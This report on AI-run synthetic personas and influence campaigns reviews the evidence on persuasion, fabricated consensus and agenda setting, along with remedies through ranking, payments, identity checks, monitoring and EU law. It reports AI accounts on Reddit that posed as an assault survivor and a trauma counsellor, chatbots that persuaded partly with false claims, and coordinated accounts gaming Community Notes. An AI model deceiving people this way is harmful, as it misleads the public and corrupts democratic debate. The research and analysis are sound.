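*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence on a real campaign. The study surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 election. The polling company YouGov interviewed them in April and again just before election day, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, and identified those from accounts that Twitter had linked to the Internet Research Agency.

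About 63% of users had at least one post from the Russian accounts in their feed, which would mean 32 million Americans. That is a loose measure of the audience, because 1% of the people in the survey, about 15 of them, accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly went to people who probably favoured Donald Trump already.

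Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed more during the campaign. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. The best estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point loss to a 0.78-point gain.

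These results are strong evidence against a large effect, but they do not rule out a small one. For nearly all the opinion measures, the team could rule out only relationships stronger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is more than the shifts Gauthier's team found after switching on X's ranked feed. The data are also correlational and dominated by a few heavily exposed partisans, so they are a poor guide to how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. The researchers could not tell which posts people actually read.

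### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to testing synthetic personas directly. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who shift their view, so deltas can be used to measure persuasion.

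The team's short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), presents the work as a response to fears that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. The AI comments reportedly earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers did not randomly assign posters to a human or an AI, so the ratio compares a model's full-length arguments with whatever people on the forum happened to write, including hasty remarks. A delta records what someone said in public on a forum that encourages members to admit a change of mind, and nobody surveyed the posters a month later. Most importantly, the posters had asked strangers to argue with them, which few readers of an ordinary feed have done.

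The personas also made false claims about themselves; the forum's moderators listed accounts that had posed as a survivor of sexual assault and as a trauma counsellor. Claims of personal experience may have persuaded some posters who would have ignored them from a chatbot. This makes no difference to an operator, but it means the experiment can't show that the arguments themselves were better.

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments, notes that the experiment involved demographic profiling without informed consent. The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results. The evidence from the best-known field test of AI persuasion therefore comes from an unpublished draft, and few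 universities are likely to approve a repeat.

### Persuasion in a conversation

Larger studies with consenting participants give stronger evidence that a language model can change someone's mind. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), voters talked to a chatbot that argued for a candidate in a national election. Trump supporters whose chatbot argued for Kamala Harris moved about 4 points out of 100 towards her. The shift was around 10 points in some of the experiments, according to heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*.

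*Science* published a second large study on the same day, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) reports that in both studies the chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, some of it false, and that tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less.

Lin's participants knew that they were talking to an AI, whereas a synthetic persona hides this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants held a text conversation with either a person or an AI, without knowing which. Others discussed a neutral subject with an AI, as a baseline. The human persuaders were online at the same time as the models, and the software blocked copying and pasting so that nobody could use a chatbot's text. The AI was more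 persuasive than even expert humans, so a model seems able to persuade people who haven't been told it is an AI.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments with paid volunteers who have agreed to a conversation nearly guarantee the first step, but on social media most people scroll past a stranger's reply. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 4 points in a conversation of several minutes, but only one in 200 people who see a persona's reply goes on to have such a conversation. If the reply itself persuades nobody, the average change among everyone who saw it is 0.02 points.

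A passing reply of thirty words also has no room for the mass of information that seems to make chatbots persuasive, and other users can answer a false claim within minutes. But people who would never argue with a stranger may still read a public exchange, and experiments on private chats don't measure its effect on them. Some covert operations, such as the one linked to the Iranian group MEK, also hold private conversations, and the chatbot experiments are a better guide to the effect of those.

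Even a real change of mind may not last. In an experiment on attitudes to transgender rights, conversations with an AI increased support, but the effect had weakened a week later.

### Drawing reactions and changing minds

An operator who keeps whichever posts draw the most replies may be selecting posts that persuade nobody. For *The impact of engagement and partisan influence campaigns*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) built their own small social network, Magpie Social, which let them measure both reactions and beliefs. They recruited Americans from across the political spectrum to discuss transgender rights, climate change, AI and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict for at least half an hour a day over three days.

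The 311 people who finished the study were in three separate groups. One group talked without interference. In the other two, the researchers secretly ran six accounts that posted 100 prepared messages, all with left-wing talking points in one group and all with right-wing ones in the other. These messages made up less than 5% of the posts. The accounts never insulted anyone or answered replies, so they were much milder than many real campaigns.

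The planted messages drew 43% more engagement than posts by participants. Right-wing messages drew 62% more replies, perhaps because the participants leaned left and wanted to argue. The messages changed beliefs much less. After the researchers adjusted for earlier views, people in the group with right-wing accounts ended up 1.3 points further right on a 100-point scale than people in the control group. The left-wing accounts also drew extra engagement but had no reliable effect on beliefs.

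The extra reactions were probably a response to politics in general, since participants' own political posts did about as well as the planted ones. A lively thread is therefore weak evidence that an operator is persuading people, though it may be good evidence of success if the operator only wants to start arguments.

In a master's thesis, *Influencing Belief in LLM-Based Agent Networks*, Burmester (2026) compared styles of persuasion on two topics, vaccination and climate change, in a simulated version of Twitter. Language models played both the human users and the bots. Bots that invoked scientific authority changed the simulated users' views fastest and furthest. Emotional bots did worse than the control conditions.

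This fits the idea that posts which provoke people may not persuade them, but the simulation's design may have produced the result. Burmester trained a separate model on 46,846 threads from r/changemyview to decide how far each message moved a user. Members of that forum reward careful argument, so a model trained on their threads would probably favour a bot that cites research. Burmester also had the resources for only a few runs of each condition. The ranking of styles is therefore a hypothesis to test on people, and it may not hold for an audience that came for entertainment.

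### The case for fabricated consensus

Fabricated consensus, which Schroeder and colleagues see as a major danger, can work even if no single post is persuasive. Their argument starts from the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many people's judgements is often better than an expert's. Averaging helps because people make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. If 100 people independently guess the cost of a bridge, the error in their average is typically about a tenth of the error in a single guess. But averaging removes none of the error if all 100 guesses come from one person, whether directly or through 100 personas.

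The number of accounts an operator needs depends on the size of the conversation, not the population. Suppose 20 residents comment on the cycle lane, 12 in favour and 8 against. An operator who adds ten invented opponents turns a 60% majority in favour into a 60% majority against. Nobody has changed their mind yet, but a councillor reading the thread might drop the plan, and supporters who feel outnumbered might stop posting. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst call this "synthetic consensus" in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* and argue that it can make fringe views look like majority opinions.

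Schroeder and colleagues add that swarms could plant the same message in communities that normally disagree. A reader who sees it from both apparent conservatives and apparent progressives may think the two sides agree. Likes from the swarm would strengthen that impression, and people persuaded by it would share the message.

The Magpie experiment gives this argument some support. Compared with the undisturbed group, people in the group with six right-wing accounts came to place themselves about 2 points further left relative to other Americans, which means they thought the country was slightly more right-wing. They also thought Americans agreed with one another less, by 4.6 points out of 100.

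But the evidence is preliminary, as Alister and colleagues acknowledge. Each group used Magpie in a different week, and its members talked to one another. One unusually rude or charming participant could therefore have affected the whole group, but the statistical tests treat the 311 people as independent. The contrast between left-wing and right-wing accounts is also less clear than it appears. The left-wing accounts lowered perceived agreement by 4.3 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance but was almost as large as the drop from the right-wing accounts.

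Alister and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how far participants' view of public opinion moved and how much their own beliefs changed. This link matters most to the theory, because if people adjust their opinions to match their peers, those whose view of the public moved furthest should have changed their own beliefs most. Three days may be too short for the process, or the sample too small to reveal it. Earlier laboratory studies, which they cite, found that exaggerating the agreement behind a post often moved beliefs towards it. Those studies measured the effect immediately and without competing posts, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how strong it is in a real feed.

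### Changing what people talk about

A campaign can change the agenda without changing anyone's opinion. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) measured this effect in Storm-1516, a Russian-aligned campaign that spreads invented news stories. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the campaign released 11 stories about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his wife had supposedly bought, including yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery.

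The stories were easy to track because almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before. Warren and colleagues counted posts on X that contained Zelensky's name and the relevant words, then compared the four weeks before each release with the weeks after it. On average, these posts rose from almost nothing to about 7.6% of all posts about the couple in the first week, then fell to about 1% in the second. Google searches followed a similar pattern, with a rise of 5.3 percentage points in the first week.

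The stories might simply have replaced other accusations of corruption. To check, the researchers had a language model classify 40,000 posts about the couple. The share that accused them of corruption rose from about 10% to 17% in the week of a release, then returned to its usual level. Spread over the whole 78 weeks, the increase is modest:

11 weeks × 6.8 percentage points ÷ 78 weeks ≈ 1 percentage point

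Accusations were therefore about a tenth more common than they would otherwise have been, assuming no other event prompted them in the same weeks. Fact-checks made up only 0.3% of the classified posts, although journalists had debunked nearly every story.

Linvill argued in an interview (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*) that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they believe. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a member of Congress, linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine. Her link shows how far the story spread, but not that it changed her position or anyone's vote.

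Storm-1516 mainly paid real influencers to spread its stories. A French government investigation of 77 of these stories found no widespread use of bot networks. The Storm-1516 study is therefore strong evidence that covert campaigns can change a conversation, but not that synthetic personas can. Influencers already have an audience, which most exposed networks of synthetic accounts lacked.

The method could still work for synthetic personas if researchers removed the network's own posts from the count. Otherwise an operator could appear to change the agenda just by posting a lot. Warren and colleagues repeated their analysis without the fifth of users with the fewest followers and found similar or larger effects. The Google searches also suggest that real people had become curious.

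### Lost trust

Synthetic personas might do damage simply because people know they exist. Schroeder and colleagues expect users to retreat into private groups or fall silent as they lose confidence that other accounts belong to real people. Some operators may even want investigators to expose them, since exposure also spreads doubt. Eady's team similarly suggests that Russia's 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

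A fall in trust is hard to attribute to AI personas. The false story about Russian bots vanishing after the Yandex strikes encouraged people to see fake accounts where there may have been none, so suspicion can grow without any AI personas. Trust may also fall because of news coverage, AI-written advertising or quarrels between real users. Researchers could separate some of these causes by telling randomly chosen members of a forum that it contains AI accounts, then measuring how often they dismiss genuine members as fake. To measure the effect of the accounts themselves rather than the warning, they would need to compare forums that had AI accounts with similar forums that did not.

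Schroeder and colleagues accept that more scepticism about unverified posts may protect people, and that some may turn to professional journalism. Suspicion is harmful when it leads people to reject real users along with fake ones.

### The dispute over demonstrated impact

In October 2026, DiResta raised doubts about the influence of AI-assisted campaigns, as she had in an earlier essay with Goldstein. In that essay, they warned against treating effort as engagement and noted that most of the campaigns OpenAI and Meta had announced by then had little impact.

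Others extend the doubt to whole elections. Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don't Panic Yet* that traditional sources of influence overshadowed generative AI in the 2024 elections. They argue that predictions of disaster underestimated how hard it is to persuade large numbers of people. Jacob Shapiro, a Princeton political scientist, made a similar case in a 2025 talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025). He saw little evidence that influence campaigns had major effects or that language models were amplifying propaganda. He also said that only China and Russia were still launching new operations, but the Iranian and Emirati cases exposed in 2026 have since contradicted this.

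Schroeder and colleagues reply that the 2016 operation is a poor guide to future ones because it depended on human labour. It also had aims other than persuasion, such as spreading distrust. Marcus and colleagues add that swarms are already emerging. They cite 968 X accounts that the US Justice Department linked to an AI-assisted Russian operation in 2024, and Doublespeed, a venture-backed company that offers to control thousands of social media accounts.

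These examples show that the tools exist and that people will pay for them, but they don't answer the critics' main objection, that attention is limited. A swarm can write a million posts as easily as a thousand, but readers have no more time than before, and the networks exposed in 2025 and 2026 mostly struggled to attract attention. The critics' evidence is also incomplete, because studies of opinion can miss fabricated consensus altogether, and a national survey would hardly register a campaign that took over one town's Facebook group. At present, the critics have the stronger case about what has happened, but their evidence supports much less confidence about small communities or better-run swarms.

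Researchers could use takedowns to estimate influence. X recently removed a network of 200,000 accounts. If a platform published which communities such a network had targeted, researchers could compare how real members posted before and after the removal, and check whether similar communities that were not targeted changed in the same way. A drop in hostility among real users would be much better evidence of influence than the number of accounts removed.

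### The 2026 midterms

Reports on the November 2026 US midterm elections describe attempts at influence more clearly than their effects. In October, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cited people familiar with US intelligence who said all three countries were active online and Russia was the most aggressive. Officials worried that foreign groups would use commercial AI tools to target the vote, but it was not clear that they were doing so.

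A case in Texas shows how a false claim could spread without a convincing persona. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that a chatbot can give such a claim more credibility than any social media post. People who ask a chatbot about a candidate have chosen the conversation, so they may give its answer the attention they rarely give a stranger's reply.

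Both reports came out before election day, so neither could measure an effect on the result. The result alone would not show one either, because a candidate can win despite a damaging story or lose for unrelated reasons. A study like Eady's would need repeated interviews with the same voters, starting before the campaign, and a record of what appeared in their feeds. Researchers who did not start collecting this data in time cannot recreate it now.

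## What can be changed in rankings, payments and account rules

Platforms can change how they rank posts, what they pay for and which accounts they accept. Each change affects a different part of the process.

| Change | What it acts on | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by surveys, quality ratings or approval across camps | Which posts people see | Operators can still count reactions and adjust |
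| No payment for fake engagement | The income an account earns | Campaigns with a political client |
| Labels and location notices | What readers know about an account | Personas that nobody has identified |
| Proof that a person holds the account | How many accounts one operator can open | People who hand their accounts to a model |
| Monitoring for coordination | Networks of accounts | Single accounts and private conversations |

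None of these stops an operator from training a model on reactions, although a different ranking would produce different reactions to train on.

### Surveys and quality ratings

A quality rating is a score for the post itself, whoever is reading it. It may come from paid raters or from software trained on their judgements. An item survey asks a random sample of users about one post, for example whether it was worth their time. A model then predicts how everyone else would answer, and the platform adds the prediction to its formula:

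score = engagement score + weight × predicted chance of a favourable answer

Under X's August 2026 weights, the insult about cyclists scored about 0.50 and the roadworks dates about 0.14 when author and reader followed each other. Suppose the model also predicts a 20% chance that the reader will call the insult worth their time and a 60% chance for the dates. If the platform adds this prediction to the score with a weight of 1, the dates rank higher, at 0.74 to 0.70. At any weight below 0.9, the insult ranks higher, so a platform can use surveys and still change very little.

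Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys. Predictions of people's answers are rough, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. Even so, when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

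Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a larger test, with more than 10 million users of Facebook's short-video feed. Meta asked some viewers how well a video matched their interests and used the answers to adjust the ranking. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Rule-breaking content fell by only 0.34%. Because the survey asked about interest, viewers who enjoy quarrels may honestly give videos of them high ratings.

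The commercial cost of ranking for quality depends on how long the company waits before measuring it. Facebook removed some quality ratings from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, which in both cases would have favoured the worse feed.

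Ranking posts by survey answers can also narrow what people see. Milli's team built a feed from participants' stated preferences, and it was less hostile mainly because it dropped opponents' attacks on the participants' own side.

### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours posts approved by people who usually disagree with each other. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) say the aim is to increase understanding and trust across divides, not to end disagreement. They call the simplest signal for this ranking "diverse approval".

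Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents of the cycle lane see three posts. One simple bridging score for each post is its approval rate in the group that likes it less.

| Post | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Total approvals | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at cyclists | 5 | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| Insult aimed at drivers | 75 | 5 | 80 | 5 |
| Dates of the roadworks | 40 | 35 | 75 | 35 |

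Total approvals put the dates last, and the bridging score puts them first. Nobody has to agree about the lane for this to work.

A photograph of a cat that 60 people in each camp liked would rank above all three posts, and Ovadya and Thorburn accept that a bridging feed might fill up with similar content. Two camps may also agree on something ugly, such as contempt for a minority. Some critics object to the goal itself, because fierce conflict has sometimes driven social change. The platform must also decide which divide matters, since a post that unites left and right may divide urban and rural users.

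The best-known working example of a bridging score is Community Notes, in which volunteers on X write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. X displays a note only if people who tend to disagree about other notes both find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) examined data up to January 2025 and found that only 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had met this standard. The team, which included X staff, also found that coordinated accounts could fake agreement between camps, and X has since added protections. A bridging score therefore makes fake agreement more valuable to an operator, although it is harder to fake than likes.

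The same idea could also be used to rank ordinary posts. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reports that in June 2025 X began asking selected users to rate posts that had drawn early likes, to develop an algorithm that finds posts liked by people with different views. According to Social Media Today, X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach during the pilot, though they might later help to highlight such posts.

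### A six-month trial on three platforms

The largest independent test of alternative rankings is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition in which researchers proposed feeds that might reduce hostility. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested three of the entries and two designs of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of volunteers in the United States. The analysis covers 9,386 people, 2,729 of whom kept the platforms' own ranking.

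Two of the five feeds moved posts up if software rated them high on qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth showed posts that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

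Together, the five feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment, which moved hostile posts down the feed. However, Piccardi's figure covers only warmth towards the other party, while part of Stray's 1.5 degrees came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party.

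The result is barely statistically significant. The team had registered ten main outcomes, and even if the changes had no effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. The effects of all five feeds were in the same direction, which lends the result some support, but the feeds shared one control group, so anything unusual about that group would have affected every comparison.

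Only two feeds had a significant effect on their own. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, and raising constructive posts while lowering outrage reduced it by 0.042. The feed closest to the cycle-lane example, with posts meant to appeal to both parties, had no clear effect. The trial gives bridging by approval less support than its advocates might have hoped, but the differences between the feeds are too uncertain to show that it works less well than the other approaches.

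The platforms lost little or no user time. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences (0.038 standard deviations), mostly in the groups that received added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Both of these feeds showed users material from accounts they had not chosen to follow.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, since politicians and other heavy posters would have a reason to write differently. That is plausible, because people learn from likes, but a trial on scattered individuals cannot test it. The trial also did not measure what happens to synthetic personas. Their operators would tailor posts to the new ranking, and a model can imitate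 a compassionate personal story as easily as an insult.

### Whether the algorithm is the main cause

A simulation suggests that better ranking might leave much of the problem in place. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 users, each a language model playing a character based on a respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the characters wrote posts about news headlines, reposted one another's posts and chose whom to follow.

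The users soon separated by party. Based on the study's index of cross-party ties, about 92% of follows were within one party. Followers were also distributed very unequally, with a Gini coefficient of 0.83, where 0 means everyone has the same number of followers and values near 1 mean one person has almost all of them. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was weak (0.11).

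In the basic version of Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform, half of each ten-post feed came from strangers' posts that others had reposted heavily, so their statement that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms does not fit that version. It does fit a second version, which showed strangers' newest posts instead. In that version, users were still separated by party, but the Gini coefficient for followers fell to 0.51 and the most popular user had 56 followers instead of about 203. The link between partisanship and popularity became stronger. The ranking therefore accounted for much of the dominance of a few voices in the simulation, but not for the separation by party.

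The fragmentation arises because reposts introduce readers to new accounts. If people mostly repost what their own side says, they find allies to follow, and those allies fill their later feeds. Changing the order of posts does not undo that network, so a remedy aimed only at the algorithm may achieve less than hoped. The experiment on X fits this account, since people who tried the ranked feed followed new accounts and kept seeing their posts afterwards.

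Larooij and Törnberg tested six changes on simulated users. A bridging feed did the most to connect users across parties, but about 87% of links were still between users of the same party. It also concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. Hiding follower and repost counts made little difference. If the simulated users behave like people, these weak results are evidence against the remedies, because the team made each change more drastic than a real platform would accept.

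That condition is hard to check. A model told to play a Republican may follow other Republicans because it has learned that this is what Republicans do, and so exaggerate the separation. The same pattern appeared with models from three companies, but those models may share the stereotype. The simulated users also could not lose interest and leave.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones. Of the 13,835 simulated users, 2,447 saw ordinary feeds and the rest saw feeds with added news. The added news raised engagement with news, as it had in an earlier study of people, and by a similar amount for each extra dose. In a test that went beyond the human evidence, moving the same two news items to the top of the feed raised engagement with news about sevenfold compared with placing them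 at random. The simulated users read all forty posts at once, so the increase may reflect how a language model processes a long prompt.

Li and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, not to replace those tests. Their comparison covered reactions to news, not whom people follow, so it supports Larooij and Törnberg's main conclusion only indirectly. The simulation is a good reason to test changes to reposting and following, but it gives little reason to give up on changing rankings.

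### Payments

A platform could refuse to pay for reactions from fake accounts, or to pay accounts that misrepresent who runs them. Either rule would remove an incentive without the platform deciding which opinions people may see. In the earlier invented example, an account earned $8 a month and cost $1 to run. If the platform withheld half the payments, the owner would still make $3 a month per account. The owner would lose money only if the platform withheld more than $7 of the $8, or 87.5%.

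Catching that much fake activity would also mean withholding money from some real people, because the errors that affect bot detection apply here too. Losing a month's payment is less serious than losing an account, and the platform can pay it later if the owner appeals. But such a rule does not affect operators paid by a government or a political client.

For those cases, Schroeder and colleagues want governments to regulate the market for manipulation, where private sellers offer anything from fake popularity to complete influence campaigns at low prices. The Turkish company BBS, with its dashboard of artificial views, is one such seller. Rules would be easier to enforce against a registered company than against anonymous accounts, though the company may be in a country whose government is also its customer. Schroeder and colleagues present no trial of such rules, so their argument depends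 on how sellers are likely to respond.

### Labels, locations and proof of personhood

An "automated" label helps readers if the account's owner tells the truth. Deceptive operators will not label their accounts, and readers may then trust unlabelled accounts more than they should. If the platform uses its own detector to apply labels, it will mislabel real people. In the earlier example, where 1% of accounts were synthetic, 84% of the accounts the test flagged were genuine.

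Paid badges can mislead users. Anyone could buy "verified" status on X without a meaningful check of who they were, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on large platforms, ruled that the badge deceived users.

In November 2025, X began to show the country or region where an account is based. This label would have cast doubt on the accounts run from China that posed as Americans and campaigned against data centres. It would not expose a domestic operator, such as the person in Kenya who posed as ordinary Kenyans, and it can be wrong about people who travel or use privacy software. The label reveals little about most users, but it may show the authorities whether a dissident who writes under a false name is within their reach.

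Proof of personhood would let a platform limit each person to one account, so an operator would need a hundred people to run a hundred personas. How much anonymity users lose depends on who keeps the proof. A platform that collects passports knows every user's name, and a court or a hacker may obtain the list. Alternatively, an outside body could check the person and send the platform only a cryptographic confirmation. Users could then keep their pseudonyms, provided nobody could link the confirmation to them.

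Schroeder and colleagues favour incentives for passkeys, cryptographic confirmations and reputation systems that work across platforms, but they doubt that proof of personhood is enough. Millions of people have no formal identity papers, biometric checks endanger privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Proof of personhood also does not show who wrote a post, since a verified person can let a model write every one.

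### Monitoring and a shared observatory

Schroeder and colleagues first propose constant monitoring for coordination. Software would look for clusters of accounts whose activity or changes of opinion match too closely to be chance. Genuine campaigners can show the same patterns, and a government could use the system against them, so the proposal includes a democratic mandate, independent audits and public reports. Before each election, platforms would test their detectors against simulated swarms of AI-run accounts. These tests can reveal weaknesses only against tactics that their designers have thought of.

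Users could receive the same warnings through an optional "AI shield", a program on their own device that labels suspicious posts and lets users hide or demote them. The program would score posts on the device, so nobody else would need to see what the user reads. An author whose post was wrongly labeled would lose some readers rather than their account, but the wrong label could still reinforce the habit of dismissing opponents as bots.

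Schroeder and colleagues also suggest using human-supervised AI agents to answer manipulation with accurate information, with everything the agents write clearly marked. They warn that too many of these agents would themselves drown out human voices.

Their most ambitious proposal is an AI Influence Observatory backed by the United Nations. It would combine anonymised signals from platforms and AI companies with reports from civil society, publish rapid warnings rated by confidence and likely harm, and keep an open database of confirmed cases. This would link AI companies' information about operators' instructions with platforms' information about accounts, but it would still miss open models run on private machines.

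The proposed governing board includes independent technologists, civil-society groups and rotating delegates from member states. Investigators have linked recent operations to several governments, so some delegates might have to judge their own governments. A smaller body of researchers and companies would avoid this conflict of interest, but it would have less authority and perhaps less access to data.

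### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including how fake and automated accounts contribute to them. These platforms must also offer a version of each feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The act does not ban synthetic personas as such.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties.

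California's bot law, passed in 2018, is narrower and puts no duty on platforms. It forbids using an undisclosed bot to mislead people in the state in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so it may not cover a persona used only to start arguments. It defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are wholly or almost wholly automated, so it may also not cover a campaign in which staff edit and publish the model's drafts.

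European enforcement has so far dealt mainly with problems related to AI-run personas rather than with the personas themselves. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) dates the fine to 5 December 2025. One ground was the misleading badge. According to SCL, the others were an inadequate register of adverts and a failure to give researchers access to public data, which outsiders need to find networks such as fox8. *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (Satellifacts, 2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies on 15 July 2026.

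Two later cases are still preliminary. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's feed because it keeps recommending more of whatever a user interacts with (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). This directly challenges the ranking loop, but the harm at issue is to mental health. The second case is closer to synthetic personas. On 3 December 2026, the Commission criticised Meta for failing to detect fake accounts, often automated, that post large numbers of fraudulent adverts (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

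Political personas will be harder to regulate than fraud, because the same post may be lawful when a real person writes it. Vergnolle (2026) raises a similar concern in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, which discusses the Commission's investigation of X's chatbot after users told it to make sexualised images of children. She asks what anyone can expect when the harm itself is disputed if regulators cannot enforce the law in that case.
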